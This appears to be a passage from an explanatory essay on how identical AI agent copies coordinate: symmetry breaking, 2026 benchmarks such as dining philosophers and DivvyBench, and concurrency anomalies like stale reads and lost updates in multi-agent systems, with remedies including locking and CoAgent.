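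The maps f₂ and f₃ tie for the maximum of 20. The tie is harmless because both copies go through the same list, so any fixed tie-breaking rule gives them the same map. If the rule is to take the first map, both choose f₂, and the copy with input 1 returns A while the copy with input 2 returns B. This avoids the collision that occurred when the copies broke a tie between outputs.

Defenders of UDT1 reply that M is at fault, and that UDT1 would succeed with a proper account of logical correlation. Suppose M's predictions must be certain and correct, both about what the program does and about what would happen if its output changed on one input alone. Then the program can't return A on both inputs. If it did, the copy with input 1 would correctly expect 0 from A and 20 from B, so it would return B. The same argument rules out returning B on both inputs, leaving only the two winning maps.

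I don't think this rescues UDT1 as a general theory.

The requirements still allow two versions of M, one for each winning map, and someone has to pick between them. Critics object that this assumes the answer, because M should be a general procedure that works out probabilities from the problem, and a symmetrical problem provides no grounds for certainty about either map. The requirements also amount to person-by-person optimality, which is enough here because both fixed maps that meet them are optimal. In the travel table, where one copy books the flight and the other the hotel, the worse equilibrium, Rome with Rome, would also meet the requirements.

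The stronger objection to UDT1.1 is the number of possible maps from inputs to outputs. With n inputs and k outputs there are kⁿ maps, because each input is in effect a separate decision. If the input consists of ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 possible inputs, and a program with two outputs has 2¹⁰²⁴ maps, or about 10³⁰⁸. A better search algorithm won't help in general. Any team problem can be turned into a choice of map by including each member's name in its input, so the hardness results for teams apply here too. The program also needs the payoffs and the probability of every input before it reads the one it received. UDT1.1 is therefore better as a standard for judging rules than as a procedure. A developer can often meet the standard without any search, by writing "agent 1 takes the first job, agent 2 takes the second" into the program.

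### Copies with the same input

If both copies receive the same input, any fixed rule makes their outputs match, as with the two coding agents earlier, so they can differ only by randomising. If each returns A with probability p, independently of the other, their outputs differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is highest at p = ½, where it is 50%. Favouring either output lowers it, and at p = 0.9 it is 18%.

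Mahajan and Yüksel cite a result that seems to contradict this: no member of a team can gain by randomising while the others' rules stay fixed. The result holds here, since a copy that always returns A also succeeds half the time if the other copy tosses a coin. But the same program runs in both places, so a copy can't change its rule alone. Changing the rule to "always A" would make both copies return A and reduce the chance of success from a half to zero.

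When five copies each pick one of five jobs independently and uniformly at random, the first can take any job, the second avoids that job with probability 4/5, the third avoids both with probability 3/5, and so on. They cover all five jobs with probability 5!/5⁵ = 120/3,125, or 3.84%. All five copies miss a given job with probability (4/5)⁵, or about 33%, so they still cover 5 × 0.672 = 3.36 jobs on average.

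| Copies and jobs | Chance of covering every job | Average number covered |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 50% | 1.50 |
| **3** | 22.2% | 2.11 |
| **5** | 3.84% | 3.36 |
| **10** | 0.04% | 6.51 |

With equal numbers of copies and jobs, the chance of covering every job approaches zero as the numbers grow, but the share of jobs covered approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Randomising may be good enough for copies searching different parts of a library, where covering most of it brings most of the benefit. It is useless when each copy has to build one part of a machine, because the machine needs every part.

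The draws also have to be independent. Two copies that start their random number generators from the same seed will pick the same job every time.

### Labels, conventions and shared signals

When two identical copies of an agent choose between two equally good options, their chance of success depends on what they can use to decide and on whether they need to pick the same option or different ones.

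| What the copies have | They must match | They must differ |
|---|---|---|
| **A fixed rule** | 100% | 0% |
| **A fixed rule and a shared random signal** | 100% | 0% |
| **Independent random draws** | 50% | 50% |
| **A fixed rule and different labels** | 100% | 100% |

A label is anything that differs between the copies, such as the inputs 1 and 2 in Dai's problem. With labels from 1 to 5, five copies can cover five jobs every time instead of 3.84% of the time. Each copy's label must also lead it to a different job. Suppose five copies have different numbers from 1 to 10, none knows the others' numbers, and numbers 6 to 10 correspond to jobs 1 to 5 again. Copies numbered 3 and 8 would then both take job 3. If every set of five numbers is equally likely, the copies cover all the jobs in 32 of the 252 sets, or 12.7% of the time.

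Identical copies can use messages to assign themselves different labels, but only if each copy makes a random draw first, because otherwise copies in identical situations send identical messages. If five copies each draw a number from 1 to 1,024 and send it to the others, all five numbers are different 99% of the time. The copies can then rank themselves by number and take the jobs in that order.

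A convention is a rule that everyone expects everyone else to follow, such as driving on the left. Copies of one program already have a convention because they break ties the same way, but agents from different developers don't. Two such agents may both work out that f₂ and f₃ are best, but if one uses f₂ and the other uses f₃, they will return the same output. A simple convention such as "take the first in alphabetical order" prevents this, provided that both agents list the options under the same names. It can't make copies without labels choose differently, and because the copies are the same, they also repeat one another's mistakes.

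A shared random signal, such as a coin toss that every agent sees, can't on average beat the team's best joint policy, because it only selects among joint policies the team could have used anyway. It is useful when the agents' interests differ slightly. Suppose one of two jobs is worth 5 to whoever does it and the other is worth 4, and both agents get nothing if they choose the same job. If a fixed rule assigns the jobs by label, one agent always gets the better job. If a public coin toss decides which label gets it, each agent averages 4.5. Two agents that toss their own coins would choose the same job half the time and average 2.25 each.

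## How language models do when they must choose at the same time

The copies in the last section either followed a fixed rule or tossed fair coins. Copies of a language model fall between these two cases. A model normally picks each word at random, according to probabilities it computes, so two copies with the same input can answer differently, but their choices may vary much less than coin tosses. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often such agents interfere with each other and what reduces the interference.

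### The dining philosophers

In Edsger Dijkstra's 1965 puzzle about shared resources, five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, they are in deadlock, because each is waiting for the neighbour on the right to put down a fork.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) makes each dining philosopher a separate language-model agent. At each step, an agent can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds or wait. It sees only what it is holding and whether its two forks are free. If two agents reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered one gets it. An agent with both forks eats and then puts them down. The agents are prompted to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible in total and share them fairly.

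An episode lasts at most 30 steps. In the simultaneous version, all the agents decide from the same snapshot of the table. In the sequential version, they take turns, and each sees what the earlier agents did. The results table shows the share of five-agent episodes that ended in deadlock.

| Agents | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| **Random play** | 13.3% | 0% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 25% | 0% |
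| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 55% | 60% |
| **Grok 4.1** | 70% | 25% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 76.7% | 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 90% | 0% |

In the simultaneous version of the dining philosophers problem, random play had the lowest deadlock rate. Deadlock occurs when every philosopher holds exactly one fork, which can happen only if they all take the left fork or all take the right. If five agents each chose a side by tossing a coin, they would all choose the same side in 2 of 32 cases (6.25%). Copies of a language model deadlock more often because they tend to find the same reason to prefer one side.

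In one episode, three copies of GPT-5.2 each found both forks free and chose to take the right one first, on the grounds that a consistent order helps. A classic way to prevent deadlock is to number the forks and have each philosopher take the lower-numbered of their two forks first. One philosopher then reaches the opposite way from the others, so they can't all end up holding one fork and waiting for another. Taking the right fork first doesn't prevent this, because every philosopher reaches the same way.

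GPT-5.2 may be no worse than random play at avoiding deadlock. With 20 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for its deadlock rate is 11% to 47%, which overlaps the interval for random play, 5% to 30%. GPT-5.2 also produced more meals per step than random play, 0.45 against 0.30. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and random play is too large to be due to chance.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 got stuck in the sequential version, even though they could see what the others had done. The logs show a different kind of failure from the circle of waiting philosophers. In Claude's stuck episodes, no philosopher held two forks or released one, and Claude spent about 36% of its actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini in the same version. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count these episodes as deadlocks because nothing progressed, but they don't take them as a sign of weaker reasoning. They suggest that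 a prompt discouraging waiting would probably help.

### What prevented the deadlocks

In February 2026, Hasan and BusiReddyGari concluded that language models have fundamental limitations when they must coordinate simultaneously. In their revised version of June 2026, they instead attributed the failure to the protocol around the model, and reported the results of changing that protocol for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed most often.

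| Change | Deadlock rate | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 90% | 0.15 |
| **One round of messages** | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| **Three rounds of messages** | 0% | 0.56 |
| **Five rounds of messages** | 5% | 0.53 |
| **Ordering rule in the prompt** | 0% | 0.73 |
| **Advice to predict the neighbours** | 5% | 0.59 |
| **Ten agents instead of five** | 10% | 1.11 |

One round of messages gives the agents little useful information. In the February experiments, messages arrived one step late, after the sender had acted, and the agents did what they had announced only 29% to 44% of the time. GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25% to 65% when it could send messages. Three rounds before each action let an agent learn its neighbours' plans and change its own, but they require four to five times as many model calls per episode. Showing Gemini the last three or five steps of the game, without messages,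 had no detectable effect.

The ordering rule tells even-numbered philosophers to take their right fork first and odd-numbered ones their left. Deadlock requires every philosopher to hold the fork on the same side while waiting for the other, so it cannot happen if they all follow the rule. The test therefore measures whether the agents obey the rule, and they did in all 20 episodes. But fairness was lower under this rule than under any other protocol tested with Gemini.

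It is less clear why ten agents did so much better than five. Suppose each of five agents independently took the popular side often enough for all five to agree 90% of the time. Ten such agents would all agree 81% of the time, so the opening move alone can't explain a fall to 10%. The fall might be explained by deadlocks that develop over several steps, since a larger group has more chances at each step for someone to act differently.

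The June interpretation is right that a short instruction can remove the problem, but the experiments provide less evidence about whether a model can find the solution itself. The default prompt told Gemini to avoid deadlock and explained the term, yet Gemini still failed in 90% of episodes. Even the advice to predict what the neighbours would do included a strong hint to wait if everyone was likely to grab at once.

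There are also reasons to treat the exact rates with caution:

- Each rate comes from 20 or 30 episodes. No deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.
- Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested the prompts and the extra message rounds only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested ten agents on Llama 4 Maverick as well, where deadlocks fell from 76.7% to 16.7%.
- An episode counts as a deadlock as soon as every philosopher is hungry and holds one fork, although any of them could still release a fork at the next step. An appendix gives another criterion, a lack of progress over a number of steps.

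Another prompt, meant to break the symmetry, also brought the deadlock rate to 0%, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The printed prompt tells agents to sometimes wait a turn or two, which varies their timing. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the low number of meals to an asymmetric rule that disadvantages philosopher 0, but the printed prompt contains no such rule. The difference matters because varied timing would break the symmetry through randomness, whereas a special rule for one philosopher would break it through a label.

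### Copies that know they are copies

In the dining philosophers problem, the agents need to act differently. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of problem with games in which agents need to act alike. Two copies of a model played a single round without exchanging messages, with two to ten actions available to each player. Each copy was shown the payoff table, was told that the other player was the same model, and gave a probability for each of its actions. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of choosing the first option wouldn't look like coordination.

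They scored each result against a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, taking the worst one if there were several. A score of 0 means the copies did as well as that equilibrium, 1 means the best possible joint payoff and −1 the worst. In the earlier table of two coding agents and two jobs, each agent tosses a coin at this equilibrium, so they choose different jobs half the time. They would score 1 if they always chose different jobs, −0.5 if they did so a quarter of the time, and −1 if they always chose the same job.

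Eleven of the 13 models had 1 to 14 billion parameters and open weights, meaning anyone can download and run them. Many of these did well in games where players gain by choosing the same action. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, for example, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt, where both players gain most by taking the same risky action. But in the anti-coordination games, where players gain by choosing different actions, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5, which is worse than they would have done by tossing coins. Larger open-weight models did not consistently score higher than smaller ones.

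The other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, run on their developers' servers and beat the equilibrium in nearly every kind of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 on anti-coordination, and its lowest scores, between 0.47 and 0.60, came in three other games. In the two-job table, a score of 0.86 would mean choosing different jobs 93% of the time. Copies with identical inputs can choose different jobs at most half the time, so Luna's copies must have used some difference between their inputs.

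That difference may have been a player number. Sinishaw and colleagues write that they queried the copies as Players 1 and 2, but in discussing the failures they write that no player index was available to break the tie. If the prompts did include the numbers, GPT-5.6 Luna may have used them as labels while the small models ignored them. Ignoring an available label is a different weakness from being unable to break a tie without one.

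Sinishaw and colleagues also tested games between two teams of two or three agents each, but only with the open-weight models, because running the other two would have cost too much. With two actions, a few of these models scored above the equilibrium in several kinds of game, but with three actions, most scored below it. These results don't show whether stronger models would do better in larger groups.

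### The symmetry trap

Many real tasks require agents to split up at some moments and act together at others. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that similar agents collide on work they should divide, and that the randomness or guesswork that prevents these collisions also separates them on work they should do together. The paper calls this the symmetry trap.

The DivvyBench test gives two agents ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. The agents choose at the same time and can't send messages. They can take a competitive target only if exactly one of them selects it, and a cooperative target only if both select it in the same step. Mixed episodes contain both kinds. An episode succeeds only if the agents take every target in time.

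All the agents in the main experiment ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. Each success rate below comes from 150 episodes.

| Method | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act on what you see (ReAct)** | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| **Choose what stands out** | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| **Predict the other agent (theory of mind)** | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
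| **Theory of Scene** | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

Predicting the other agent's choice is of limited help because the other agent is also predicting. If each expects the other to take the red ball, both switch to the blue one and collide there. After the first step, when agents could also use each other's past choices, they predicted the other's target correctly about 30% of the time in the competitive setting, where they most needed accurate predictions, and over 90% of the time in the cooperative one.

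Yuan and colleagues instead prompt each agent to reason in four stages:

1. It describes the current situation.
2. It works out whether its role already assigns it part of the work. The roles in DivvyBench are "leader" and "follower".
3. It decides whether each target needs both agents, should go to only one of them, or has stages that they should take in turn.
4. It works out a division of labour for the whole team and does its own part.

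Both agents put the targets in an order that each can work out alone, such as alphabetical order, so that they arrive at the same division. They take the first target together if it is cooperative, and use their roles to divide competitive targets between them. The prompt tells the agents to use such an order, which gives them a convention much like the dining philosophers' ordering rule. The agents still have to work out for themselves what each target requires. When Yuan and colleagues removed that stage, success in mixed episodes fell from 99.3% to 18.0%.

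The roles matter only because they are different. With randomness turned off, agents using Theory of Scene completed 0.7% of the competitive episodes when their descriptions were identical, 92.7% when they were called "A0" and "A1", and 100% when they were called "leader" and "follower". All three versions completed every cooperative episode. Making the model's sampling more random helped much less than adding labels, and at the highest setting tested, agents with identical descriptions completed only 11.3% of the competitive episodes.

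The problem in the competitive setting is the kind of randomness. Suppose each agent picked one of the remaining targets with equal probability. The two would choose different targets with probability 7/8 at first, then 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2 as the targets ran out. They need only four successful steps and could collide up to six times, so they would finish in time in about 98% of runs. A simple random draw would do nearly as well as Theory of Scene in this setting. It would be almost useless in the cooperative one, where the agents would start with a 1 in 8 chance of matching and could fail to match only twice.

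ReAct, the simplest method, had succeeded because each agent chose the first target on its own list and the lists were in the same order. When one agent saw the list reversed, ReAct's cooperative success fell from 96.7% to 0%. Theory of Scene still succeeded in 93.3% of cooperative and 83.3% of mixed episodes.

The trap affects some models more than others. With GPT-OSS-20B, ReAct completed 92.7% of the competitive episodes, more than twice its rate with the main model. Theory of Scene averaged between 98% and 100% on all four models tested, which ranged from 9 to 35 billion parameters. Its lead also varies by task. In GovSim, where five agents harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take too much, the resource lasted for an average of 85.2% of the game with Theory of Scene, compared with 59.2% with the best alternative. In the cooking game Overcooked, Theory of Scene led the best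 alternative by only about 12%.

### Agreeing without talking

Agents that only need to make the same choice must agree on which option stands out, but they don't need labels. Economists call such an option a focal point. People asked to name the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger often say 1, 50 or 100, although any number would work equally well.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models either picked an answer freely, guessed what someone else would pick, or tried to match a partner. They answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

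The measure of success is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Players who choose at random score about 1. In a large group, if 70% choose one of four options and 10% choose each of the other three, two players match with probability 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52, for a score of 2.08.

The models outscored people when both picked freely, which suggests that models' free choices vary less than people's. When trying to match, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People often used cultural knowledge that their partner would share, while the models tended to choose the middle option. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option raised their scores to the human level or above. Asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect.

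Longer reasoning didn't clearly help either, and sometimes hurt, when Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning settings. The larger model's logs often contained elaborate arguments that ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in a list whose order had been shuffled. Models from the same family matched one another more often because their answers were less varied. That lack of variety would hurt them in the dining philosophers problem, where agents that all make the same choice can deadlock.

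A label can come from the situation itself. In one bargaining game, each player's position on a 9 × 9 board was enough to determine who should get each disk. The two players each assign every disk either to themselves or to the other player. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. GPT-oss-120B, playing against recorded human choices, produced few disputes and behaved much like a program that gives each disk to the nearest player.

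### Giving the agents a die

Without labels, agents that need to make different choices have to use randomness. *LoopBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, tests for symmetry-breaking strategies in groups of language-model agents.

*Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, November 2026) tested whether agents would use a source of random numbers if they had one. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6.2 Astra and Qwen3.8-27B. In a preliminary test, they had to choose each of two states with a probability they could calculate from the situation. They chose the more probable state every time, even when they had calculated the probability correctly. One model explained, "I have no random number generator here". When they got a random number from a tool, their choices followed the correct probabilities.

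In the main experiment, 81 agents occupied a triangular grid, and each took one of three roles. An agent had a conflict with each neighbour that shared its role, and the goal was to eliminate all conflicts. Each agent saw only its own role and those of its six neighbours, and it had no memory. Each agent also had a die, a tool that picked a role at random using weights the agent supplied. The prompt described the die as optional.

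An agent can get stuck with one conflict if two of its other neighbours hold one of the remaining roles and three hold the other. Switching would give it two or three conflicts, so an agent that only ever improves its own position stays put, and the grid may never reach zero conflicts. When shown this situation in isolation, Claude Opus 5.5 used the die to leave its role in 21 of 96 queries. On average, it gave a weight of 0.74 to staying, 0.26 to the role with two conflicts and 0.003 to the role with three. GPT-6.2 Astra and Qwen never used the die to leave, and DeepSeek did so in 4 of 2,096 queries. Without the die, no model left.

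On the full grid, Claude eliminated every conflict in both of its runs, after 22 and 34 rounds. From the same starting position as Claude's first run, GPT-6.2 Astra and DeepSeek still had 17 conflicts each after 40 rounds, and Qwen had 22. Claude said it rolled a die because a neighbour in the same position would reason the same way, so only chance could separate them. That argument is sound for agents that move at the same time, but neighbours on this grid never did. The die helped instead by letting an agent accept a small loss that could lead to a better arrangement later.

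A second experiment did involve simultaneous moves. Twelve agents travelled around a three-lane track, six in each direction. At each step, an agent could go straight ahead, move ahead into a neighbouring lane or stay put. If two agents tried to enter the same cell, neither moved. Wang tested only GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 here. Each model started from two different positions, both with and without the die.

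Claude's agents sorted themselves into one-way lanes in all four runs, including those without a die. Without the die, about half of their head-on encounters ended with at least one agent getting through in the same round, compared with about a fifth for GPT-6.2 Astra. When a blocked agent faced the same view again, Claude changed its answer about half the time and GPT-6.2 Astra about one time in twenty. GPT-6.2 Astra's agents never sorted into lanes without the die, and on average about three of the twelve were blocked each round. With the die, at least one agent got through in about half of their encounters, fewer than 1.5 agents were blocked per round on average, and the agents sorted into lanes from one of the two starting positions.

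Extra randomness can also slow agents down. Claude's answers already varied enough without the die. With it, Claude's lanes settled at round 72 instead of 49 from one starting position, and at round 76 instead of 62 from the other. Wang ran each combination of model, die and starting position only once, so differences of this size could be chance.

### Which findings agree

The clearest finding across the experiments is that similar agents tend to make similar choices, which helps when they need to match and hinders them when they need to differ. Small additions outside the model can also make a large difference, as an ordering rule did for the philosophers, labels with a shared convention did in DivvyBench, and a die did for GPT-6.2 Astra in the lanes. Raising the sampling temperature did little in DivvyBench, and Wang reports that it changes the wording of answers but not how often a model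 accepts a costlier option.

Advising agents to predict one another nearly eliminated deadlock in Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiment, while Yuan and colleagues' agents fell well short of full success even with theory of mind. These results seem to conflict, but the tasks make different demands. The dining philosophers avoid deadlock if even one of them waits or reaches for the fork on the other side, and their prompt suggested waiting. In DivvyBench, two agents have to choose different targets at one step and possibly the same target at the next, and a wrong prediction can make either step fail.

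Stronger models have been tested, but on different tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in two-player games, where they may have had player numbers to use. Wang's study includes more recent models from leading developers. The two most prominent, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, behaved quite differently from each other. When an answer left GPT-6.2 Astra blocked, it usually gave the same answer again, so greater capability doesn't by itself make copies act differently. Neither model was tested in the dining philosophers or DivvyBench experiments described here, so the rates from those experiments may not apply to them.

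## Agents reading and changing the same data

In the experiments above, agents mostly clashed by making incompatible moves at the same moment. Agents that work on shared files, records or running services can also clash when they act at different times, if one relies on something it read earlier that another has since changed. Database designers have long had names for these kinds of error, and three of them matter here.

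### Stale reads, lost updates and write skew

In the earlier example of a stale read, an agent orders a ticket after another agent has changed the price. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives another example, in which an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight reservation. While the agent spends several seconds on the draft, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books a flight for 14 June.

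A lost update occurs when two agents read the same version of the data and each saves a new version, so the later save erases the earlier one. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent speeds up a function in a shared file while another fixes a bug elsewhere in it. Each saves the whole file, so the later save removes the other agent's work, and neither agent notices. Khan reproduced this kind of loss in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own test.

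Write skew is harder to spot because the agents change different things. Suppose a website has two servers, at least one of which must stay on, and two agents each want to update a different server. Each agent checks that both servers are running, concludes that it can safely switch off the one it wants to update, and does so. The site goes down. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes write skew as a broken constraint that neither party, acting on its own view, could have broken alone.

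Many databases offer snapshot isolation, in which each user works from a frozen copy of the data, and the database rejects a change if someone else has changed the same item in the meantime. *TOKI* (2026), which lists the guarantee needed to prevent each fault, notes that this stops lost updates but not write skew. In the server example, the agents change different items, so the database doesn't reject their changes.

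### Why slow thinking makes conflicts likelier

Yang and colleagues point out that a language model takes seconds to minutes to reason, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. The longer an agent reasons between reading data and acting on it, the more likely another agent is to change the data in the meantime.

Suppose other agents change a file once an hour on average, at random times. A program that reads the file and saves its result 10 milliseconds later has about a 1 in 360,000 chance of missing a change. An agent that reads the file and thinks for two minutes before saving has a 3.3% chance (1 − e^(−1/30)).

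Agents also read widely before they act. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoAgent* that agents search entire code repositories and list everything on a cluster of machines. If an agent relies on 30 files that each change once an hour, there is a 63% chance that at least one changes while the agent thinks for two minutes. The old contents stay in the agent's context, the text it works from, until it rereads the file or receives the new version.

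How often stale reads occur depends on how the agents' work is organised. Khan ran 100 sessions of each of three workflows with GPT-4o. Stale reads occurred in 1% of sessions when a planner finished before an executor began, in 35% when three agents worked in an overlapping pipeline, and in 100% when an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either changed it. Khan built the workflows to produce these differences and does not offer the rates as estimates for real systems.

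### The faulty canary

Lyu and colleagues recorded a conflict between two agents on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, software that manages services across a group of machines. Each service runs from an image, a packaged version of its program. A faulty update had put three services, including one called geo, on a bad image.

A repair agent had to find every affected service and restore the correct image. Meanwhile, a release agent had to prepare a canary for geo, a trial copy that would later receive a small share of the live traffic. Its instructions were to read geo's current image and create the canary from the same one. The two agents' steps interleaved as follows:

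1. The repair agent listed the services and found three with the bad image.
2. The release agent read geo's image, which was still the bad one.
3. The release agent created the canary from that image.
4. The repair agent restored the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. Nothing raised an alarm, because the canary would not run until the next release. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the canary would have had the correct image.

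| Order | What happens | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|
| **Repair, then release** | the release agent copies the repaired image | correct |
| **Release, then repair** | the repair agent finds four bad services, including the canary | correct |
| **Overlapping** | each agent misses the other's change | bad |

A common precaution is to give each agent its own things to change. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instructs the members of a team to work on separate sets of files. But the canary agents had kept their writes separate, since the repair agent changed only existing services and the release agent only created a new one. They failed because the release agent read geo's image too early and the repair agent read the list of services too early. Keeping writes separate prevents lost updates, but it doesn't prevent stale reads or write skew.

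Lyu and colleagues claim that no stronger model would have acted differently. That seems overstated, because the repair agent's closing check listed the new canary. The agent decided that the canary was outside the incident it had to fix, but a more careful agent might have looked at the canary's image. Even a careful agent, though, could not have noticed the canary if the release agent had created it just after the closing check.

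### Could the agents have taken turns?

The canary run was not serializable. Lyu and colleagues require that running the agents one at a time in some order would have produced the same final result. Everything each agent read must also match what it would have seen at its turn in that order.

Checking every order soon becomes impractical, since ten agents can take turns in 3,628,800 ways. Database designers use a quicker test, the precedence graph, which has one node for each agent. An arrow runs from agent X to agent Y if X used an item before Y did and at least one of them changed it. This covers three cases:

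- Y read something that X had written.
- Y overwrote something that X had written.
- Y changed something that X had read.

An arrow from X to Y means that X must come before Y in the equivalent order. If the arrows form no loop, any order that follows them gives the same result as the actual run, so the run is serializable.

The canary's graph has a loop because each agent has to come before the other. The release agent read geo's image before the repair agent changed it, and the repair agent listed the services before the release agent added one. The lost update and the two servers produce the same kind of loop.

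The flight booking for the wrong date passes the serializability test. The flight agent read the date before the other agent changed it, so the graph has only one arrow, and the result is the same as if the flight agent had finished before the change. The graph would contain a loop only if the agent that changed the date had also looked for bookings to move and found none. Serializability guarantees that the result matches what the agents would have produced by running one at a time in some order, which may not be the order the user wanted.

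The test also rejects some harmless runs. Suppose agent 1 reads a setting, and then agents 2, 1 and 3 overwrite it in that order. The arrows between agents 1 and 2 run both ways, so the run fails the test. But no agent reads the values that agents 1 and 2 wrote, so the outcome is the same as if agents 1, 2 and 3 had run one after another in that order. Passing the test is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a run to be serializable.

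### Why the standard remedies suit agents badly

Two-phase locking makes agents wait for one another. An agent takes a shared lock on an item before reading it and an exclusive lock before changing it, and keeps all its locks until it has finished. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same item, but while one holds an exclusive lock, no other agent can lock that item. So no agent can change what another has read until the other has finished. Agents deadlock if they form a loop in which each is waiting for a lock the next one holds.

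The agents deadlocked in the canary case because both began by reading widely. The release agent couldn't add a canary while the repair agent held a lock on the list of services, and the repair agent couldn't change geo while the release agent held a lock on it. After about 16 seconds, the system broke the deadlock by cancelling the release agent and undoing its work. The release agent then started again and waited for the repair agent to finish. The whole job took 53.1 seconds, slightly longer than the 50.2 seconds the agents needed when they took turns. Locks are practical in databases because they last only milliseconds, but an agent may hold one through minutes of reasoning.

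Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without locks. The system records what each agent reads and keeps that agent's changes in a private buffer. When the agent finishes, the system checks whether another agent has changed any of the data since it was read. If not, the system publishes the changes. Otherwise, it discards them and the agent starts again.

In the canary case, the release agent had read the whole cluster at the start, so each of the three repairs invalidated its work. The agent lost about 32 seconds of work, and the job took 63.7 seconds. The check also cannot distinguish a serious change from a harmless one, such as a new line in a log that the agent had read. A private buffer is of little use on a live cluster, where an agent often must see the effect of one change before deciding on the next.

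Some systems run the check only when an agent has something to save. In three of Khan's 100 pipeline sessions with such a system, one agent read a ticket, the ticket's author revised it, and the first agent then passed along a decision based on the old version. The system never checked what the first agent had read because that agent had saved nothing.

Forking gives each agent its own copy of the data, and someone merges the copies at the end. Programmers often do this with Git, which tracks versions of code. Git flags edits to the same lines, but it doesn't check whether the combined program works. A reviewer could check, but would have to work out from the merged code what each agent intended.

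*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two agents update different parts of Django, a framework for building websites, and both edit a file of shared test settings. When their changes are merged, one agent's settings override the other's. The affected tests still pass, but they no longer test what their author intended.

*BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (2026) uses the term "merge skew" for two copies that are each consistent but cannot validly be combined, for example because one agent followed version 1 of a policy and the other followed version 2. Forking wouldn't have protected the canary either. The repair agent's copy would have contained no canary, the release agent's copy the bad image, and their changes would have merged without conflict. Nobody can fork a running cluster or a payment service anyway.

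Compensating actions avoid the need for copies. Each step comes with an action that reverses it, such as cancelling a booking, and if a later step fails, the system runs these actions in reverse order. Database designers call such a sequence a saga. Sagas suit live systems better than buffers or forks, but the reversal begins only when someone notices a failure, and both canary agents reported success. Other agents may also have acted on a change before the system reverses it. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed.

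### Notifying agents instead of stopping them

CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' system, relies on the ability of language-model agents to judge whether a change affects their plans and to repair the affected parts without starting again. Ordinary database transactions lack this ability.

The system handles every tool call that the agents make. At launch it puts the agents in a fixed order, and it aims for the result they would have produced by taking turns in that order. If agent 1 comes before agent 2, three rules apply:

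- **Reading:** agent 2 sees agent 1's changes, but agent 1 never sees agent 2's.
- **Writing:** every change takes effect immediately. If agent 1 changes something that agent 2 has already changed, CoAgent undoes agent 2's change, applies agent 1's and then reapplies agent 2's.
- **Notification:** if agent 1 changes something that agent 2 has already read, CoAgent sends agent 2 the new value before its next step. Agent 2 decides whether its work depended on the old value and repairs whatever did.

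Suppose a product costs £80, agent 1 has to set the price to £100, and agent 2 then has to raise it by 10%. The final price should be £110. If agent 2 acts first, it raises the price to £88. When agent 1's change arrives, CoAgent restores £80, sets £100 and reapplies the 10% rise, which gives £110. If agent 2 had instead set the price to £120, CoAgent would record agent 1's late change without applying it, because the £120 would have replaced it anyway.

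Notifications go only from agents earlier in the order to agents later in it. Lyu and colleagues show why with an example in which one agent sets x to half of y and another sets y to half of x. If both numbers start at 16 and each agent responds to the other's changes, x becomes 8, y becomes 4, x becomes 2, and the agents never stop. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 8, the second sets y to 4, and both are finished.

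In the canary case, the repair agent came first in the order, so it was right not to see the canary, which did not exist yet at that point in the order. When the repair agent fixed geo, CoAgent notified the release agent, which had read the old image. The release agent checked geo again and corrected the canary's image with one command, keeping the rest of its work. It finished the correction 6.4 seconds after the repair.

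| Method | Seconds | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|
| **Taking turns** | 50.2 | correct |
| **No coordination** | 31.8 | bad |
| **Two-phase locking** | 53.1 | correct |
| **Optimistic control** | 63.7 | correct |
| **CoAgent** | 32.8 | correct |

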